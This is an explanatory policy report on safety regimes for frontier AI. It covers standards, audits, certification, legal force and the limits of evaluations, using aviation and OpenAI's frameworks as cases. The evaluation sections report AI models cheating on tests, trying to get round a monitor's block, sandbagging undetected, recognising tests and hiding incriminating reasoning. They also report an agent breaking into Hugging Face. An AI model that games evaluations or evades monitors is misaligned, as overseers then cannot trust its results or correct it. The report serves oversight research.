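# Safety standards for AI systems: audits, evaluations and the path to national and international law

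## What a safety regime consists of

A safety regime is the set of requirements, tests, outside checks and penalties that governs whether a company may build, sell or run something dangerous. Aircraft, medicines, food and household electrical goods each have one. Many of these regimes developed after a disaster. The United States, for example, made approval before sale compulsory for medicines only after a 1937 preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

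For the most capable AI systems, governments and companies have put together only parts of such a regime, and in 2026 they have been doing so under pressure from events. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during one of the company's internal tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Calls for "testing", "audits" and "certification" followed. People often use these words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about what any given law or promise achieves.

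### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability. Rules can identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them or by their performance. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. This threshold is convenient for lawyers because a company can work out the number before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger, since a more efficient training method could produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Brundage and colleagues prefer to count any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That follows the risk more closely, but the threshold moves constantly and somebody has to measure it.

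The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from those who build on it or use it, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot. The New York law puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The other five terms are easiest to distinguish with an invented example. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 99 of 100 requests, drawn from a fixed list, for help in making a dangerous pathogen. This rule is a safety standard, which is a written requirement used to judge whether a model, process or company passes or fails.

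An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. In this example, the tester gives the model the 100 requests and counts 97 refusals. Judging whether 97 is good or bad requires the standard.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The auditor asks whether the company tested the same model it sells, whether it ran the test five times and reported only the best result, and whether anyone at the company could have overruled a failing result. An audit therefore establishes who checked the claims and how thoroughly, and auditors can express that thoroughness as a grade called the assurance level.

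Certification is a written statement by a recognised body that a product, process or company meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, puts its certification mark on 22 billion products a year. A certificate lets a buyer rely on a check without repeating it. A maker needs one only if buyers or the law require it.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. When an applicant or holder fails to meet the requirements, the authority refuses or revokes the licence. The effect depends on what is licensed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a panel of experts advising California in November 2026 to license and de-license AI auditors. Under that proposal, a model could fail a licensed auditor's tests and still go on sale unless another rule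 forbade it.

### One aircraft, from design rule to recognition abroad

Commercial aviation has all of these links, and the Boeing 737 MAX 10 went through most of them in public view. Boeing introduced the jet at the Paris air show in 2017. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the smaller MAX 8 killed 346 people, as KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) recounts, and in 2020 Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. New design requirements came from the Act and from recommendations by US accident investigators. To enforce them, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made Boeing change the flight control system and fit an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

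The tests came next and included thousands of hours of flying. On 20 October 2026 the FAA issued an amended type certificate, its formal finding that the design meets all applicable design and safety requirements, along with an updated record authorising production, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). Boeing had already built a handful of the aircraft, which were waiting for certification. A type certificate therefore also serves as a licence, because airlines cannot receive the aircraft until the FAA issues it.

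The FAA can certify an aircraft with known faults. In late September, Boeing disclosed a glitch in the 737 MAX 10's navigation software. *FAA certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that the FAA judged the glitch posed no safety concern and certified the aircraft without requiring a fix. Regulators certify that a product meets requirements, and someone has to decide which faults those requirements cover.

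American approval was not enough for other countries. WestJet, the Canadian airline due to receive the first MAX 10, still needed its own regulator's consent. On the day of the FAA's decision, a Boeing executive expected the Canadian and European authorities to finish in "probably a couple months". Countries can shorten this step by relying on each other's work, and in aviation that trust depends partly on audits of the national regulators.

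The 737 MAX 8 shows that a safety regime can have a standard, tests and a certificate but little independent checking. Over the years, the FAA had handed so much of the checking to the manufacturer that Boeing certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, as Brundage and colleagues recount from a congressional investigation. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39 percent of them reported undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

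The stricter process that followed caused problems too, because it was slow. Certification came more than nine years after the Paris show, partly because of technical problems such as a faulty engine anti-ice system, and Airbus gained market share in the meantime. No AI developer could work at that pace. Developers change their models constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The aircraft case is a good guide to the parts a safety regime needs, but a regime for AI would have to work much faster.

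### Which links exist for a frontier model

In December 2026, frontier models in the United States are subject to some of the early parts of a safety regime and almost none of the later ones. Developers largely write their own standards. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them), but, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains, it leaves companies to design their own risk management. Evaluations are plentiful. Developers run their own, and British and American government institutes have tested some models before release. Audits are at an early stage. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California has passed laws to set up a framework for private verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

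No American authority issues anything like a type certificate for a model, so a foreign regulator has nothing to recognise. California has no power to order an immediate shutdown, and the recommendation to create that power is not binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. A federal bill with the same aim was still in committee in late November. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that the country still had no comprehensive federal legislation. The European Union has a statute, which works differently.

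### The argument for outside checks

The usual argument for having someone other than the developer check an AI system's safety has three premises and a conclusion, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. Some harms fall on outsiders, people who neither build the system nor buy it. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test. Against this, courts can send the bill back to the developer, as California's attorney general is trying to do in a suit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, and a company that expects to pay for damage has its own reason to prevent it.

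2. Developers know more about their systems than anyone else. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, and most outside evaluators get no better access than an ordinary user. Yet developers may hold more data without having more understanding, since government testers have found safety problems before release that the developers then had to fix.

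3. Competition rewards speed. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or to sign off early so that a product can meet its launch date. A sceptic can answer that competition rewards safety too, and point to the aviation leaders who championed federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought their industry could not reach its commercial potential without it.

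4. So a developer's own word is not enough. The trouble with this conclusion is that an outsider's word may be little better if the outsider hopes to be invited back: Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

The first three objections are probably weaker than they look. Liability compensates victims only after the harm, and only up to the amount the company can pay. A victim also needs evidence, most of which is in the developer's files, and that leads back to the second premise. If developers do not fully understand their own models, there is still good reason for an outside check, though its purpose becomes finding what they missed rather than what they concealed. In the market, buyers can pay extra only for safety they can see. Where they cannot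 see it, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. Aviation leaders in the 1920s wanted government action because their own assurances of safety did not persuade enough people to buy tickets.

The fourth objection is stronger. It gives no reason to trust the developer's word, but it does mean that outside checks must be designed carefully, because a badly designed check may be worse than none if people rely on it.

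The argument does not assume that developers lie, since an honest company that is in a hurry and mostly hears from its own staff can mislead itself. It also does not by itself show that the remedy must be an audit, because the state could instead force companies to publish more and let the public judge. Brundage and colleagues reply that some details should stay secret, such as those that would help an attacker get round a model's safeguards, and that much of the rest needs an expert to interpret. That seems right for the most sensitive material, but less obviously so for material such as test methods, which system cards (the reports that companies issue with new models) often leave out without any security reason that an outsider can see.

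The argument for outside assessment also doesn't establish who should do it. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to match private salaries and to keep up with the technology. Many of them work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have an interest in the answer, but the salary problem is real.

### Four degrees of legal force

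The same requirement can bind a developer tightly or hardly at all. For example, several companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before California required large developers to publish them. A framework may read much the same after such a change, but the consequences of ignoring it are different. There are four degrees of force, which are separate from strictness because a company's voluntary promise can demand more than a statute does.

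The weakest instrument is a company's promise. A developer that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation, and it can also rewrite the promise. Promises that companies make jointly or to a government are also voluntary. In *United States*, his survey of the country's frontier AI rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement between the administration and leading AI companies, among the voluntary measures.

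A contract or purchasing condition comes next. A government department might refuse to buy a model without a recent audit, or an insurer might charge more to cover it. A developer that breaches the condition can lose a sale or an insurance payout, or have to pay damages. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. Buyers can introduce these conditions quickly because they don't need a new law to do so. But the conditions affect only developers who want that customer's business, and third parties harmed by the model can rarely enforce the contract.

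A statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees to it. How strongly it deters violations depends on the penalty. Under the RAISE Act, a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Act singles out "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6 percent of their annual revenue. A statute also applies only within the state or country that passed it, although New York's covers models that operate there wherever the developer has its headquarters.

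A treaty binds states, so its obligations normally apply to developers only once each state writes them into domestic law. It also requires a higher standard of proof, because the parties may be rivals who expect each other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues use "treaty-grade verification" to mean a check that would remain reliable even if the audited side took every opportunity to deceive, and they do not think anyone can yet audit a frontier developer to that standard.

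## What a safety standard for AI can require

Promises, contracts, statutes and treaties can enforce only what is written down, and the wording determines what an auditor can check. A drafter can write rules about how the developer makes decisions, which protections it installs, or what result it achieves. Scholars of regulation usually call these management-based, prescriptive and performance-based rules. Plainer names are process, design and outcome standards. The invented clauses below all address the danger of a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

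### Three clauses for one danger

A process standard requires the developer to follow a procedure:

> Before each release, the developer shall assess in writing whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack. An executive with no sales targets shall then approve or refuse the release.

An auditor can quickly check whether a company followed the procedure by asking for the assessment, comparing its date with the release date, and finding out what the executive's bonus depends on. But a company can follow the procedure exactly and still write a poor assessment and release a dangerous model.

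A design standard requires a particular safeguard:

> The developer shall run an automated filter over every request and reply, and shall block help with exploiting unknown software flaws unless it has verified the customer's identity.

To check compliance with a design standard that requires a filter, an auditor can read the filter's settings and send forbidden requests through every product to look for gaps. Some gaps are deliberate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, for unauthorised actions, except in one programming interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. That exception seems reasonable, but a rigid design standard would forbid it unless the drafter had thought of it. A filter can also run on every product and still miss most attacks.

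An outcome standard sets a limit on harm and leaves the method to the developer:

> The developer shall ensure that its model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing or assisting a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion.

A limit on the probability of an attack comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is by far the hardest requirement to check. A model ten times over the limit would still have a 99 percent chance of getting through its first year without such an attack, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a model complies. The auditor has to judge an argument about how many attackers there are, how often the filters fail and how much damage would follow. A drafter could replace the probability with a test result, for example that ten skilled testers with 200 hours each must fail to get a working attack out of the model. An auditor can check that result,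 but its value as a safety requirement depends on how well the test measures the risk.

Company rules mix the three kinds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a new rule for the company's most serious internal alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An auditor could check that by comparing timestamps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets an outcome standard for releasing the company's most dangerous models. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two competent auditors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the safeguards minimize the risk sufficiently.

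### Company policies as first drafts

Developers wrote the first detailed requirements for frontier models in their own safety frameworks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, describes the usual structure. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds the safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This if-then form suits a standard well because developers don't have to spend money on extra safeguards for harmless models.

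California's SB 53 then made the frameworks enforceable by requiring large developers to follow what they publish. Within weeks, a dispute arose over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards its framework prescribes against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also called its own wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

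The framework's wording seems to support the watchdog. In its table, "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk. The safeguards column lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without that condition. OpenAI could point out that the heading of the safeguards column calls them "guidelines". But the company also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so nobody could confidently check the condition its defence relied on.

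To turn such a framework into a common standard, a legislator would have to change more than its ambiguous phrases. Companies can amend their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rolled back a pledge to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk. This makes sense for a company that can't control its competitors, but as a common rule it would let the least careful developer lower the requirements for everyone else.

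### From "High" to "Critical"

The cybersecurity part of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, both of which use terms from computer security. An exploit is a working method of attack through a software flaw, a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone |
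| What OpenAI must do | Put safeguards in place before release, and secure the model during development | Put safeguards in place during development as well, and halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards are |

OpenAI has not always described the levels the same way. Its later post *Strengthening cyber resilience* places models that can develop zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" at High, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical.

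To classify a model, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can order deeper studies, including tests by outsiders. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group also weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence, so no score automatically determines the classification.

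The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the model without "definitive evidence" that it reached the threshold. Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out ability at the next level, Critical, in Astra, which it had not yet released.

The automated tests were of limited help. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6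 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

The company's specialists also gave Astra a goal, up to 64 helper agents and the source code of two widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and it took another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Within 12 hours, it found a way to take over the operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

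OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra Critical, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Whether the evidence met the written definition is debatable, because the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the specialists' trials covered two products. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which was probably right because tests show only the minimum a model can do. But a company in more of a hurry could have used the same definition to keep the same model at High.

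It's also hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt development. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August once new security requirements were in place. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An auditor judging compliance would need to know when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework leaves that for OpenAI to decide.

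### Who must comply, and which models are dangerous

The levels High and Critical describe how dangerous a model is, while the numerical thresholds in statutes mostly determine who has to comply. California and New York both set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, which concerns both compliance and danger because the law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk".

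Developers can estimate training computation with simple arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations.

The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to a model's ability, and it is becoming a worse one. In 2025 OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well under the American threshold. Models also gain ability from computation after training. Astra's attack on the browser took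 29 hours with up to 64 agents, and none of that computation counts towards the training total. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the large model's ability with little computation.

Lawmakers can fix the problems with a training-computation threshold, but each fix makes it more complicated. A rule could count the computation used for fine-tuning, for producing training data, or for training the large model behind a distilled one, but developers and regulators would then argue about what belongs in the total. A lower threshold would keep up with gains in efficiency, but it would also cover more and more harmless models.

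One alternative is to base coverage on a model's abilities. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, including distilled models with unexpected gains. This tracks danger much better, but it is circular as a legal trigger, because a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues to cover systems within a year of the best requires less testing. European law combines approaches by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users.

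Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would escape the heavier American duties, however dangerous its model. A test based on yearly spending on AI research would cover it.

The amount of computation used to train a model is probably a good enough basis for deciding who must run tests, as long as regulators can add models that fall below the threshold. Regulators shouldn't use it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

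### Who writes standards, and how long it takes

The most widely recognised technical standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work through committees of national members. Their main standard for organisations that develop or use AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a process standard: an organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Accredited firms can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

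ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on what a model can do, requires no tests for cyber or biological danger, and defines no level of risk at which a developer must stop. It applies equally to a frontier developer and to a hospital that buys scheduling software, so it could hardly include such requirements. A certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing risk. A certified company could still release a model that helps attackers break into power stations, provided it had followed its procedures.

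In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. It published its AI Risk Management Framework, another process document, in January 2023, two years after Congress ordered it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, tests frontier models and develops guidelines with the companies that make them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is closer to daily practice than either, but if it set the standard, its members would be writing their own rules. In 2025 it wrote that a lack of technical standards for capability tests made results hard to compare, and it presented its members' methods as emerging practice rather than a finished standard.

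ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. OpenAI went from the first model it treated as High to the first it placed at Critical in seven months.

### Is it too early to write standards?

A common objection is that standards written now would lock in immature methods. Astra is good evidence for this objection. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both tests it once used to identify High cyber ability, because its models had become too good for the tests to measure further improvement. If a law had named those tests in 2025, companies would have had to keep running them, and auditors checking them, while learning almost nothing from the results. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

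Because tests go out of date, the usual solution is to write outcome standards, which name the harm to prevent and leave the methods open. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would rely on a single standard of this kind. An instruction to keep the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks low still applies when a test becomes obsolete. But outcome standards are vague, and under one like OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, a developer that wanted to release a model could nearly always argue that it had complied. Vague wording also shifts power to whoever interprets it, which for now is mostly the developer.

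The objection is strongest against rules that name particular tests and safeguards. It is much weaker against duties to keep records, report results or give someone the authority to stop a release, because those duties don't depend on the current state of testing. A statute could set these duties and the required outcome, and leave the tests to an annex that has an expiry date and that a technical body must revise every few months. It could also require developers to replace any test on which their models score close to the maximum. European law already separates legal duties from technical detail by relying on harmonised standards, though this works only if the standards are ready in time. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and that audit findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

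Such an arrangement depends on a body that can revise tests far faster than ISO does and that has enough expertise to resist pressure from the companies. Without such a body, outdated tests would stay in force or lapse with nothing to replace them. But waiting for the methods to mature leaves in place whatever standard each developer has written for itself.

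## What safety evaluations can and cannot show

A safety evaluation can measure a model's abilities, its behaviour or its safeguards, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other two.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous without safeguards, so testers usually switch off the developer's filters first. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Such a success proves that the model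 has the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it a lower bound, because the model may be capable of much more.

A behaviour evaluation measures what a model does when it has a choice. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked the tested model's action as unsafe. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. These rates apply only to the situations tested, and OpenAI warns that a clean result doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

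A safeguard evaluation checks whether protections hold against someone trying to defeat them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27 percent against Sol, and more attempts would presumably raise those chances.

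| Evaluation | What a bad result establishes | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do at least this much under these conditions | These testers, with this much effort, did not get the model to do it |
| Behaviour | The model does this in some situations | The behaviour was rare or absent in the situations tested |
| Safeguards | This attack gets through | These attackers did not get through in the attempts they had |

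Clean results support only the conclusions in the last column, though developers and regulators would like to draw stronger ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common flaw that reviewers find in safety reasoning.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. Testers choose the instructions, supply tools, allow enough time and computation, and remove the model's tendency to refuse. If they do this badly, a model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

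A time limit can decide the result of an evaluation. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so testers who stopped every run at 40 hours would have recorded a failure more than half the time. AISI has found that letting an agent use more computation changes its measured capability and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. Experts also misjudge how long a test will remain unsolved. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results further.

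To argue that a model lacks an ability, testers should raise the budget until the score stops rising, give the model the tools a real attacker would have, and read the records of failed runs in case the cause was trivial, such as a missing program. Even a thorough argument covers only the elicitation methods its writers know about, so they should also leave a margin for techniques invented after the test. In 2024, AISI published a template for such an "inability" argument about cyberattacks.

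A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. That doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being pushed, but testers who report that a model can't do something now have to rule out sandbagging.

Successful attacks in evaluations also need qualifying. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation,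 or that a model could evade a capable security team. The result is a minimum for what the models can do on this network, and applying it to a bank or a hospital would need further argument.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Tests of behaviour and safeguards also have to deal with failures that are rare but serious. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

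(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. If people use the model a million times, that result is compatible with about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials can't distinguish these rates. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97 percent chance of passing all 300 trials, and would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

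To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short questions with automatic marking, but not for long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

By the same reasoning, testers can confirm an ability that a model shows often with few trials. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95 percent confidence that its success rate under those conditions is at least 78 percent.

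The 3/n rule also tends to understate risk, because its assumptions often fail. Test questions are rarely independent. If 300 prompts are rewordings of 10 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 10 trials, and the bound rises to about 26 percent. Agents can also affect one another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

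The trials also don't usually resemble real use. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, and they can repeat and share any they find. OpenAI tried to make its trials more realistic by simulating Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company considers this more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than outside it, where people use the model differently.

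If an automated grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and then runs them again, a clean result shows mainly that the training fixed those particular failures. OpenAI guards against this by writing some tests after training ends. It also takes half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, from an attacking program that it did not use to generate training data.

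### When the score itself is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that testers can tell a pass from a failure. METR could not do so reliably for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It tried to measure Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

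METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

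METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, because the long-term trend and other scores, which OpenAI supplied, suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement was reasonable, but METR's own evaluation contributed little to it. AISI found that every model it tested, not only Sol, tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, and that Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

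Sometimes the test questions themselves are flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. Three experts had checked each of its 500 problems before OpenAI released it in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. For many of the flawed problems, the marking program rejected correct solutions because they lacked details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

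Those flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so flaws in the test may partly explain the apparent slowdown in progress near the top. Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written, and every frontier model the company tested could recite parts of some problems or their solutions.

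OpenAI recommended a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit using AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. The best models were passing 80.3 percent, or 587 tasks, which is more than the number of sound tasks, so they must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the first count and 105 by the second. Lax marking probably explains some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

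Outsiders could find faults in these tests because the problems were public, but publication also let the answers into training data. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons have to stay secret. Secrecy protects them from memorisation, but it also means far fewer people can notice marking errors.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines behaviour evaluations most, because a model that behaves well only when tested will pass them.

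Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if it showed awareness of a test and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

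Later models have made the problem harder to measure. OpenAI tracks how often Astra reasons about being graded, rewarded or monitored, but can count only what Astra writes down. OpenAI also found that, compared with Sol, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If references to testing became rarer, OpenAI would have trouble telling whether the model noticed tests less often or wrote about them less.

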